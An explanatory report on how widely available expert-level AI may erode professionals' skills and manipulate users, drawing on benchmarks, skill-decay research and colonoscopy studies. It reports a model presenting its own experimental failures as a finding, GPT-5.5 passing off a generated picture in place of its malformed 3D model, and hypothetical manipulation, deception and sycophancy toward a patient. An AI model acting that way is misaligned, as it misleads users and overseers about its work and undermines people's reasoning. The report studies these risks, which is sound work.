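# Deskilling and manipulation when expert-level AI is widely available

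## What deskilling and manipulation mean, and why cheap expertise raises both risks

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a tool now does the work. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. For decades, sociologists have studied deskilling and philosophers have studied manipulation. Both are now practical questions because artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do much professional work at low cost and give people advice they used to need a professional for.

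In a hypothetical case, a woman of fifty has had a burning pain in her chest for a month. Her doctor enters the symptoms and test results into an AI system, which answers that she has acid reflux, gives a clear explanation, and names a drug. The doctor agrees and prescribes it. The patient is still uneasy because heart disease can feel much the same, so that evening she describes her symptoms to the same system on her phone. It gives the same answer, and she takes this as confirmation.

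If the answer is right, the doctor has saved time and the patient has had a second opinion for almost nothing. But a doctor who works this way every day gets little practice in reaching a diagnosis alone, and may get worse at it. The patient cannot tell whether the system named that drug because it suits her or because the company behind the system earns money when people buy it. A doctor who has lost the habit of judging may be less likely to notice a poor choice of drug and warn her.

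### How good the AI is, and how many people use it

Both risks would be small if AI gave poor advice that few people took. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents an OpenAI test based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years' experience on average. Graders compare the AI's output with an expert's without knowing which is which. In September 2025, they rated the output of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's 47.6% of the time on 220 tasks, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

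GPT-5.5 does far worse on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects that includes architectural plans, animated advertisements and 3D models. A model passes a project if human evaluators judge its version at least as good as the one a paid professional delivered. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by the Center for AI Safety in July 2026, reports a pass rate of 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the best model it covers. When the index was released less than a year earlier, the best model passed 2.5% of projects. Much of the gap between GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval and its 6.3% here probably comes from the kind of work. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which language models produce readily, while many of the freelance projects require specialist design software.

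Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI models could do its own employees' jobs. Six models attempted eleven tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. They count this as failure because a manager would have sent back every piece of work the two models produced. They also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably on the first try. Hong (2026) tested the two newest leading models and four others for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* in November, and again none met the employee standard.

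AI in late 2026 therefore does much well-defined work at a professional standard but still fails at much open-ended work. This level of ability is awkward for both risks because the output is good enough for people to rely on, while the remaining errors can take an expert to spot. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader without research training would have been unlikely to catch this mistake.

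*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) cites estimates that more than a billion people already use some form of generative AI. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of graduate medical trainees in which 85.5% said they used AI tools for clinical decisions, academic writing or research, and 97.1% said they had received no formal teaching about AI. The price is also low. For the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5.

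### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and learning it wrong

If the doctor in the example loses some of their ability to reach a diagnosis alone, they have undergone deskilling. Tsim and colleagues describe this as regression through disuse, citing a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. *Never-skilling* is when a novice, such as a medical student who has relied on AI from the start, fails to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. Tsim and colleagues describe a second-year resident (a doctor in specialist training) who handed in an AI-written patient note, flawless in structure and detail, but struggled to explain its reasoning when asked.

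*Mis-skilling* means learning the AI's errors as though they were knowledge. If a system tends to read chest pain in women as reflux, a student who studies hundreds of its answers may learn to do the same, even when working without AI. Tsim and colleagues point to an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who saw no explanation, and their confidence stopped tracking whether they were right. This is evidence that bad explanations mislead people in the moment, but it doesn't show that the errors persist, which mis-skilling in the full sense requires.

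The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A doctor who has lost a skill may regain it through practice. Someone who never learned it needs the training they missed, and someone who learned it wrong has to unlearn it first, which is hard when they feel sure of themselves. Even without AI, people are poor judges of their own ability. Tsim and colleagues cite a study in which 157 first-year medical students examined simulated patients, and 95% to 98% overestimated how well they had done.

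For this reason, researchers look at *unaided performance*, meaning how well a person does a task without AI. The most direct way to detect a loss of skill is a *withdrawal test*, in which researchers give people AI, take it away, and compare their unaided performance with their own earlier results or with that of people who never had it. A high score with AI is weak evidence of the person's own skill, as the resident's flawless note shows.

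This research often discusses two habits. *Cognitive offloading* means handing mental work to a tool, as when someone stores a phone number rather than memorising it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. Offloading is often sensible. Few people regret that they can no longer do long division quickly, since calculators are reliable and always available. The harm depends on whether the tool can fail or be absent, and on whether people need the skill to check the tool. Both conditions apply to diagnosis but barely apply to long division.

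An older use of "deskilling" concerns jobs. Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had worked as a coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers split skilled work into planning, which management keeps, and simple steps, which lower-paid workers can carry out. A machinist who once worked out from a drawing how to cut a part now tends a machine that follows a programmer's instructions. The machinist may still know the craft, but the employer no longer needs it, pays less, and gains control over how the work is done.

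Either kind of deskilling can happen without the other. The doctor in the example may lose ability while keeping the same title, pay and duties. A hospital might also hire staff with little training to follow an AI's instructions, which would be deskilling in Braverman's sense even if no individual lost a skill. Over time the two may reinforce each other, because people in a simplified job stop practising whatever the job no longer requires. But Braverman's thesis is about who controls work and what it pays, so evidence for it does not show that any person's abilities have declined.

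Technical research on AI has paid little attention to the personal kind. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of some 18,000 papers from the leading AI conferences of 2025 and found ten on threats to cognition and mental health, and none on deskilling. A keyword search can miss papers that use other words, and medical journals have taken up the subject, but that doesn't explain so large a gap between these counts and the hundreds of papers on other safety topics.

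### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, uses *persuasion* to mean any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Much persuasion is harmless or useful. If the AI tells the patient that a trial found the reflux drug effective, links to the trial and mentions the side effects, it is trying to persuade her, and she can weigh the evidence and refuse.

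*Manipulation* is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. For example, the patient might mention that her mother died of stomach cancer, and the system might then bring up the death each time she hesitates over an expensive scan. Everything it says may be true, and the scan may even be worth having, but the reminders influence her through fear and give her no better grounds for deciding. *Deception* is manipulation that works by causing a false belief, for instance if the system tells her that pharmacies have stopped selling a cheaper drug when they have not.

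Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which changes how a choice is presented, for example by listing the cheapest drug first.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden. Suppose the system writes to the patient, "Think what your children will go through if you put this off." She recognises the guilt trip, but it still moves her. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, so on their view this appeal is something else, perhaps pressure. Michael Klenk holds that manipulation can be open. On his view, a manipulator is careless about whether the influence helps the other person see their reasons, so the guilt trip can qualify. The disagreement matters for policy because labels and disclosures would do much to prevent manipulation if it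 had to be hidden, but if Klenk is right, a system could disclose everything and still manipulate.

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate, but it is unclear what counts as deliberate in a language model. Their experiments measure two things that an observer can see. *Propensity* is how often a system uses manipulative tactics, and *efficacy* is how much it changes people's beliefs or actions. Propensity corresponds to what they call process harm, because an attempt to subvert someone's reasoning wrongs them even if it fails. Efficacy corresponds to outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. The European Union's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes. It prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

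A system can also mislead people without anyone intending it. *Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate. If the patient opens with "I'm sure it's only reflux", a sycophantic system will tend to agree with her instead of giving an independent second opinion.

### Why people buy what they cannot judge

Patients were in this weak position long before AI. Economists call a service a *credence good* when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. A shopper can inspect a chair before paying, and a diner knows after the meal whether the restaurant was good. A patient whose pain goes away does not learn whether the drug cured her or she would have recovered anyway. The same holds for much legal advice, car repair and financial planning. People pay experts because they lack the knowledge to decide for themselves,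 so they also cannot tell whether the expert served them well.

This gives the adviser power. A dishonest expert can sell too much treatment, provide too little, or charge for work that nobody did. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) explains why the usual remedies work badly. Customers cannot punish bad experts by choosing better ones, because they cannot tell which are better, and courts can help little because fraud and negligence are often impossible to prove. Customers who expect to be cheated may stay away altogether, which hurts honest experts too.

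On the hopeful view, cheap AI makes it harder for experts to take advantage of their clients. A patient who can get a free second opinion from an AI arrives better informed, and a doctor who knows this has less room to overtreat. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) gives this as one possible effect of AI and cites earlier studies in which markets worked better once customers knew more. The argument is strongest for people who had no adviser. Someone who could never afford a lawyer loses little by asking an AI that is right most of the time.

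The opposite expectation is that AI moves the power to the companies that supply it. Patients today consult thousands of doctors, whose errors and interests differ. If most patients and doctors consult a handful of systems, a single fault or commercial decision can affect many of them at once. Anthropic (2026), which sells such a system, lists among its research questions what happens to a society's beliefs when much of the population consults "the same few models".

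A second opinion catches fewer mistakes when both advisers tend to be wrong about the same cases. Suppose two advisers each give a wrong diagnosis in one case out of ten. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about the same patient in one case out of a hundred, and a second opinion exposes most mistakes. The chance that both are wrong is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the error rate of each and *r* is the correlation between their errors. If *r* is one half, both are wrong in 5.5 cases out of a hundred. If *r* is one, both are wrong in ten out of a hundred, and the second opinion exposes no mistakes. A doctor and patient who ask the same AI are close to this situation. A patient who uses a rival company's system does better, but only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

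People also can't simply ask an AI to check the AI's work. In one freelance project from the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 had to deliver a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was crude and malformed, and GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a picture of the model. Catching this required opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry. The Center for AI Safety had built an automated judge for such work and tuned it on earlier AI models until its overall pass rate matched that of human evaluators. But it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans passed 6.25%. It still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so such a judge can help compare systems, but it could not replace people who could recognize good work.

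So which expectation comes true depends partly on how many independent systems there are and partly on whether enough people can still judge the advice for themselves. Anthropic also raises the second problem when it asks how paralegals, junior analysts and other beginners will become experts if AI takes over the tasks that used to build expertise.

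## How a skill fades when a machine does the work

A person can lose a skill to a tool through a series of sensible choices. Suppose the doctor with the reflux patient used to diagnose every case of chest pain alone. The AI does well on routine cases, so the doctor hands those over first and some harder ones later. For these cases, the doctor no longer lists the possible causes, weighs one test result against another, or finds out a week later that the first guess was wrong. With less practice, the doctor is slower to think of rarer causes and less sure in judgement. Working alone then feels harder, so the doctor turns to the AI more often.

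Reliance on AI can grow quickly. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that the share who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. The survey recorded how confident people felt but did not test their skill, so it is better evidence that AI use grew than that skills declined.

The doctor has few ways to notice the loss, because results with the machine's help still look good. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that the damage stays partly hidden while cases are familiar and appears when they become harder or unusual. Asking people about their own skills doesn't help much either. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) warns that professionals may not know how far their skills have slipped and often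 play it down, so the study looked at what writers do to maintain their skills.

### Bainbridge and the control room

Engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the human operator, who usually has to watch the system and take over when it fails.

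Taking over from the machine requires skills that the operator has stopped using. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments. A beginner overshoots, then corrects too far, and the process swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine work.

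Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge added that operators learn how a plant behaves by experimenting with it, and that they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. The first automated plants ran well partly because their supervisors were former manual operators, still "riding on their skills". Their successors would not have those skills, which is now called never-skilling.

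Watching a machine work is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is also unclear on what grounds the operator should overrule it.

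Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) builds this into an economic model of workers who use AI, in which the AI's reliability determines both how often workers need their own skills and how often they practice them. If a system fails once every three years instead of every week, its operator will be out of practice when an emergency comes.

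### How fast unused skills fade

Bainbridge argues from other people's studies and from experience of real plants, and gives no rate of skill loss. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled 178 results from studies that tested people at the end of training and again after a period without practice. The average loss was 0.95 standard deviations, which means that after the gap a typical person performed about as well as someone at the 17th percentile had when training ended.

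Performance fell more on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions (1.15), than on physical ones (0.75). Accuracy fell by 1.00 and speed by 0.32. This could help explain why people don't notice their own decline, since they may still work at their usual pace while making more mistakes.

The average loss did not rise as steadily with time as the paper's summary suggests. It was 1.01 for gaps of one to seven days, 0.65 for gaps of one to three months, and about 1.3 for gaps of over a year. The last figure, which the abstract gives as 1.4, is based on only three results. The studies used different tasks, so the loss after a short gap can look larger than the loss after a long one if the skill tested fades more easily.

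A later and larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), pools 1,344 results on skills that involve movement. It finds that without practice, people lose half of what they gained from training in about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy and 13 months when measured by speed. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a smaller analysis of training relevant to workplaces, finds an average loss of only 0.38 and no clear relation between the loss and the time without practice.

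These figures probably overstate how much skill an established professional loses by using AI. Of the results Arthur and colleagues collected, 88% came from laboratories, where people typically learned a task and then stopped doing it completely. A doctor with twenty years' experience knows the work far better than those participants knew their tasks, and still handles some cases without AI.

### A worked example

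The effect of partial practice is easier to see with numbers. The following rule is an illustration, and no study supplies its values. Let full skill be 1, and suppose that

skill next month = 0.95 × skill now + 0.05 × share of cases done unaided.

Someone who does every case alone keeps a skill level of 1. Someone who does none loses 5% of the remaining skill each month and is down to half after about 13.5 months. That decline is close to the 2025 estimate for speed and slower than the one for accuracy. Someone who does 40% of cases alone falls to about 0.84 after six months and 0.72 after twelve. The decline then slows, and skill levels off at 0.4, where practice restores skill as fast as it is lost.

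That assumes the person keeps doing 40% of cases alone, but people who feel less sure of themselves may hand more cases to the machine. Suppose the share done alone starts at 40% and shrinks in proportion to skill, so that someone with half their starting skill does only 20% of cases alone.

| Months | Skill if the unaided share stays at 40% | Skill if the unaided share shrinks with skill |
|---|---|---|
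| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 24 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 60 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The two people's skills are hard to tell apart for the first year. After five years, one person's skill has nearly levelled off, while the other's is still falling towards zero. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) analyses a loop of this kind, in which people base delegation on their short-run performance, and delegation then reduces the practice that builds later skill. In that model, people who start with different levels of skill or reliance can end up far apart even though nobody has an incentive to let their skill decline.

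The 5% rate could be badly wrong for any given job. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a simulation study covering four fields, reports fitted decay rates that differ by a factor of about 25. The physical skills of flying are among the slowest to fade, and exam knowledge is among the fastest. Each rate comes from a single measured decline, so the model was bound to fit, and the fit is little evidence that the model is right.

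### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

Airline pilots are a good group to study because they have worked with capable automation for decades. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator and switched off the automation piece by piece. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours. All had trained thoroughly in flying by hand on basic instruments, but only two said they still practised it at least sometimes.

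The pilots' manual flying skills had held up well. During the arrival, without the autopilot or the display that tells a pilot how to move the controls, they strayed from one of 48 assigned courses. They strayed from assigned speeds somewhat more often than with the autopilot on, but the researchers judged this to be rustiness.

The pilots did worse at navigation. Normally a flight computer tracks the aircraft's position and directs it to the next leg of the route. The researchers took the computer away and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, which all of them had once learned to do but none still practised. Almost all could tune the radio and reach the beacon, but four never set the final course printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must give up the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading away from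 the airport. One of the 16 pilots made none of these errors. They could still work the equipment, so the failure was in keeping track of where they were and what came next.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults, then made some instruments fail. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked on it. Five of them didn't check the other altimeters, and all five drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading went wrong, 15 pilots followed the false figure until the stall warning went off, and half of the 16 set it off four times or more. Most pilots could tell that something was wrong but had more trouble working out what it was and what to do about it.

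Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow along while the computer navigates keep their skills, and pilots who "set it and forget it" lose them. But inattentive pilots might make more errors whatever their history with automation. The study also has no earlier scores and no comparison group, so it shows a weakness but doesn't prove that these pilots were once better. In an older experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. They too found that pilots could still control the aircraft but were much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of their position.

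This split puts professions that consist mostly of judgement at greater risk. A surgeon's or dentist's manual skills may stay fairly reliable through a period of disuse. Diagnosing a patient, reviewing a contract or auditing accounts is much more like the pilots' navigation, because it requires keeping track of where a case stands, deciding what to do next and noticing when one piece of information doesn't fit the rest. If these abilities fade fastest, people in such professions would keep little of their skill after long reliance on AI. Extending the findings on pilots to these professions is an inference, but Arthur and colleagues' comparison of cognitive and physical tasks supports it.

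### An accounting firm that forgot how to do the accounts

In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) traced the whole process at a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. They conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at the firm. They studied accounting for fixed assets, which are things like buildings and machinery that lose value over the years. National rules treat that loss differently for a company's accounts and for its taxes, and an accountant has to track the difference.

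In 2008 the firm bought software that did this automatically. Accountants entered what an asset had cost and how to depreciate it, and the software produced a finished report laid out like the official tax form. It also suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask, which one accountant copied and pasted into her replies. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. One of them recalled that with such a system "you don't really need to know that much yourself". The firm made one employee responsible for keeping up with the rules and passing them on, and a colleague admitted to tuning out during the training sessions.

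After seven years, managers replaced the software with a company-wide system that lacked these functions. They didn't realise how much the accountants depended on the old software, and the employee who knew the rules left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about figures that did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax returns, because the old software had always done so and some staff did not know the step existed. The firm called in consultants from the company that had made the old software. The accountants then taught themselves from manuals, tax law and old client files, and by mid-2017 their skills were clearly recovering.

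Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe two feedback loops. In one, the software spares accountants effort and makes few mistakes, so they no longer track its steps, check its reports or keep their knowledge current. Their skill falls, the task becomes harder to do alone, and they rely on the software more. In the other, work gets done faster and nothing goes wrong, so managers see no reason to insist on training, and skills across the firm decline further.

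The researchers never tested anyone's skill and relied on what people remembered years later. Two of the accountants had also joined the department around the time the software arrived and had never learned the finer points, so their case was closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. But these limits don't easily explain why the firm, which had done this work by hand before 2008, could not do it properly in 2015. The loss came to light because managers chose to remove the software, which was still working.

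### When the loss is worth bearing

The firm's accounting manager still considered the automated software highly beneficial, according to Rinta-Kahila (2024), in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, and blamed the trouble on complacency. That view can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a professional gets 80% of cases right before AI arrives. With AI the figure is 90%, but after some years of relying on it the same person gets only 70% right alone. If the AI is available for a share *a* of cases, average accuracy is

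0.9 × *a* + 0.7 × (1 − *a*).

This exceeds 80% whenever *a* is more than one half. A professional who has the AI for nine cases in ten averages 88%, so clients are better off than before despite the lost skill. If the professional had kept the old 80%, the average would be 89%. An employer who looks only at averages would therefore gain one percentage point by preserving the skill, and the practice needed to preserve it would take time and cause some extra errors.

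The calculation leaves out two things that count against relying on the AI. It holds aided accuracy fixed at 90%, but some of that accuracy may come from the person catching the AI's mistakes. If people with weaker skills catch fewer mistakes and aided accuracy falls to 86%, the AI has to be available for more than 62.5% of cases to beat the original 80%. A later section looks at whether people who lose skill miss more errors. The average also counts all mistakes equally. If an AI service fails across a whole hospital, many errors happen at once, and there may be nobody nearby who is in practice.

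### The skills nobody missed

The strongest reply to the worry about deskilling is that people have always lost skills to tools and rarely want those skills back. Long division is one example, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, who take skill loss seriously, give cursive handwriting and manual gear-changing as others. Keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that could go into learning a useful one.

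Research on earlier tools supports this reply. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' arithmetic and problem-solving. It also cites a review of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, that links technology use to a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. The evidence on older adults is weaker than it looks, because people may stop using their devices as their cognition declines. The calculator evidence is stronger, but those students had teachers who could keep teaching them arithmetic.

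Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might break the pattern because it can compose people's thoughts for them, whereas earlier tools took over only storage and calculation. They call this a hypothesis with early and limited support. A more practical difference is that people need to check a language model's output but rarely a calculator's. The accountants remained legally responsible for reports they could no longer check, and a doctor who signs a prescription is in the same position.

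## What happened to doctors' skills after AI arrived

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for skill loss because each examination gives a result that researchers can count. The doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

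AI systems for colonoscopy analyse the video and mark possible growths. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it.

### Four clinics in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly use AI in colonoscopies perform without it. Four Polish clinics installed an AI system in late 2021 as part of a larger trial, and it was then active on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before installation with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after installation, when doctors were still getting used to the system. The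 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

Before AI arrived, these doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, working without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. This fall of 6.0 percentage points amounts to about one fewer patient with a detected adenoma in every 17 examined. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −10.5 to −1.6 points, so the true fall could be large or small, but the data are hard to reconcile with no change.

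Budzyń and colleagues also adjusted for patients' age and sex, which gave an odds ratio of 0.69. The odds are the number of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma divided by the number in which they did not. Before AI, the odds were 226 to 569, or about 0.40. Multiplying by 0.69 gives odds of about 0.27, or a detection rate of 21.5%. The adjusted fall is therefore almost seven percentage points, slightly larger than the raw fall.

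The fall was very uneven. The published counts give these rates for the four clinics:

| Clinic | Before AI | After AI, working without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the total fall. Their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. In general, those who started highest fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. That could explain why clinic 3 fell further than clinic 2, but it does not easily explain why the average of all four clinics fell, since the researchers did not select them for unusually good results that autumn.

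### What else could have lowered the rate

In the trial, the date determined which patients had AI, but nobody could randomly assign patients to the months before or after AI arrived, so anything else that changed that winter might have lowered the rate. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, considers differences between the patients before and after a major concern.

The recorded differences between the earlier and later patients are too small to change the adenoma detection rate much. The later patients were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. The medians suggest that the share aged 60 or over fell from about 55% to about 50%, which would lower the detection rate by roughly one percentage point. The later group also had more men (45.4%, up from 38.0%), and men have more adenomas,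 which would raise the rate by about half a point.

Unrecorded differences between the patients are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 after, including those done with and without AI. The new patients may have come for different reasons, but the reason is missing for 35.1% of patients before AI and 39.8% after.

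Those reasons can make a large difference to the detection rate. In Norwegian clinics, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56.4% of patients under surveillance and 29.7% of patients with symptoms (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Even with that gap, the rate would fall by six points only if surveillance patients' share of the whole group fell by more than 20 percentage points and symptomatic patients took their place. A hidden change in the mix of patients could therefore explain the whole Polish result only if it was very large.

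Haste is a more plausible alternative explanation. Doctors search mainly while withdrawing the camera, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long this took. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of newly trained doctors, the group that spent 0.8 minutes longer on withdrawal had a detection rate 5.3 points higher. The extra time may not have caused all of that difference, but the result suggests that saving a minute per patient could lower the detection rate by several points. Any haste would itself be an effect of AI if the Polish doctors hurried because they had got used to software catching what they missed, but not if they hurried because more patients were waiting.

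The examinations done with AI give another reason for doubt. On AI days in the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients (186 of 734), below the 28.4% they had reached before they had AI. The gap is small enough to be chance. Or something about that winter, such as the patients or the pace of work, may have lowered the rate both with and without AI. Doctors may also have been searching less carefully even with AI on, with the software making up only part of the loss. All four clinics adopted AI at about the same time, so there is no clinic without it to help decide between these explanations.

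Some critics point out that the study's secondary outcomes did not fall significantly. These outcomes help show how much harm the lower detection rate did, but they cannot explain why the rate fell. The average number of adenomas found per examination dropped from 0.54 to 0.43. This is about a fifth, similar to the fall in the detection rate, but the number varies so much between patients that the drop could be due to chance. Advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. Doctors found cancer in six patients before AI arrived and eight after. The growths they missed were therefore probably small, although advanced adenomas are too rare for a study of this size to detect a modest change.

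### Lost skill or relaxed attention

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They had decades of practice and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and three months is a short time for such a skill to fade. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. They cite two experiments. In one, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps. In the other, people reading mammograms (breast X-rays) detected less when they expected computer support.

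van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favourable account. When a tool reliably does part of a job, they argue, doctors practise that part less and turn to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation, and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. But the Polish figures do not show that the doctors got better at anything else, and the patients examined on AI-free days were in exactly the situation in which the old skill was needed.

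Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in a letter published alongside, worried that the study left out sessile serrated lesions, which are harder to spot than ordinary adenomas and are not counted in the detection rate. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that the loss could be larger for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They also described their study as hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

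If doctors lose access to AI, those who had only stopped searching carefully might recover within days, while those who had forgotten what to look for would need to learn it again.

### Norway and Japan

Pedersen and colleagues tested this by removing the AI completely. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed colonoscopies without AI, then with it, then without it again, 5,013 examinations in total. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 mm, which doctors can record without waiting for a laboratory to confirm that they are adenomas.

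The six experienced doctors, who had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The odds ratio between the first and last periods was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely for these doctors, but a loss of up to about five percentage points would still fit the data.

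Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would fit relaxed attention better than lost skill. A simpler possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on AI, so stopping had little effect on them. They found no more polyps with AI than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that such doctors may be reluctant to use it.

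Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors in the randomised trials may have done worse than usual on their AI-free days, which would make the trials exaggerate how much AI helps. The Norwegian study compared doctors' performance with AI to their performance before they had used it in the study, and found no benefit for experienced doctors. This fits the suspicion but does not confirm it. Zhou notes that one would have to check whether the doctors working without AI in each trial had also been using it.

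A Japanese study challenges the Polish one more directly, because its doctors also switched between working with and without AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Kudo, Ide and colleagues (2025) studied three years of examinations at a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 4,712 examinations, matching patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with detection rates of at least 25% kept improving, and those who started lower showed no significant change.

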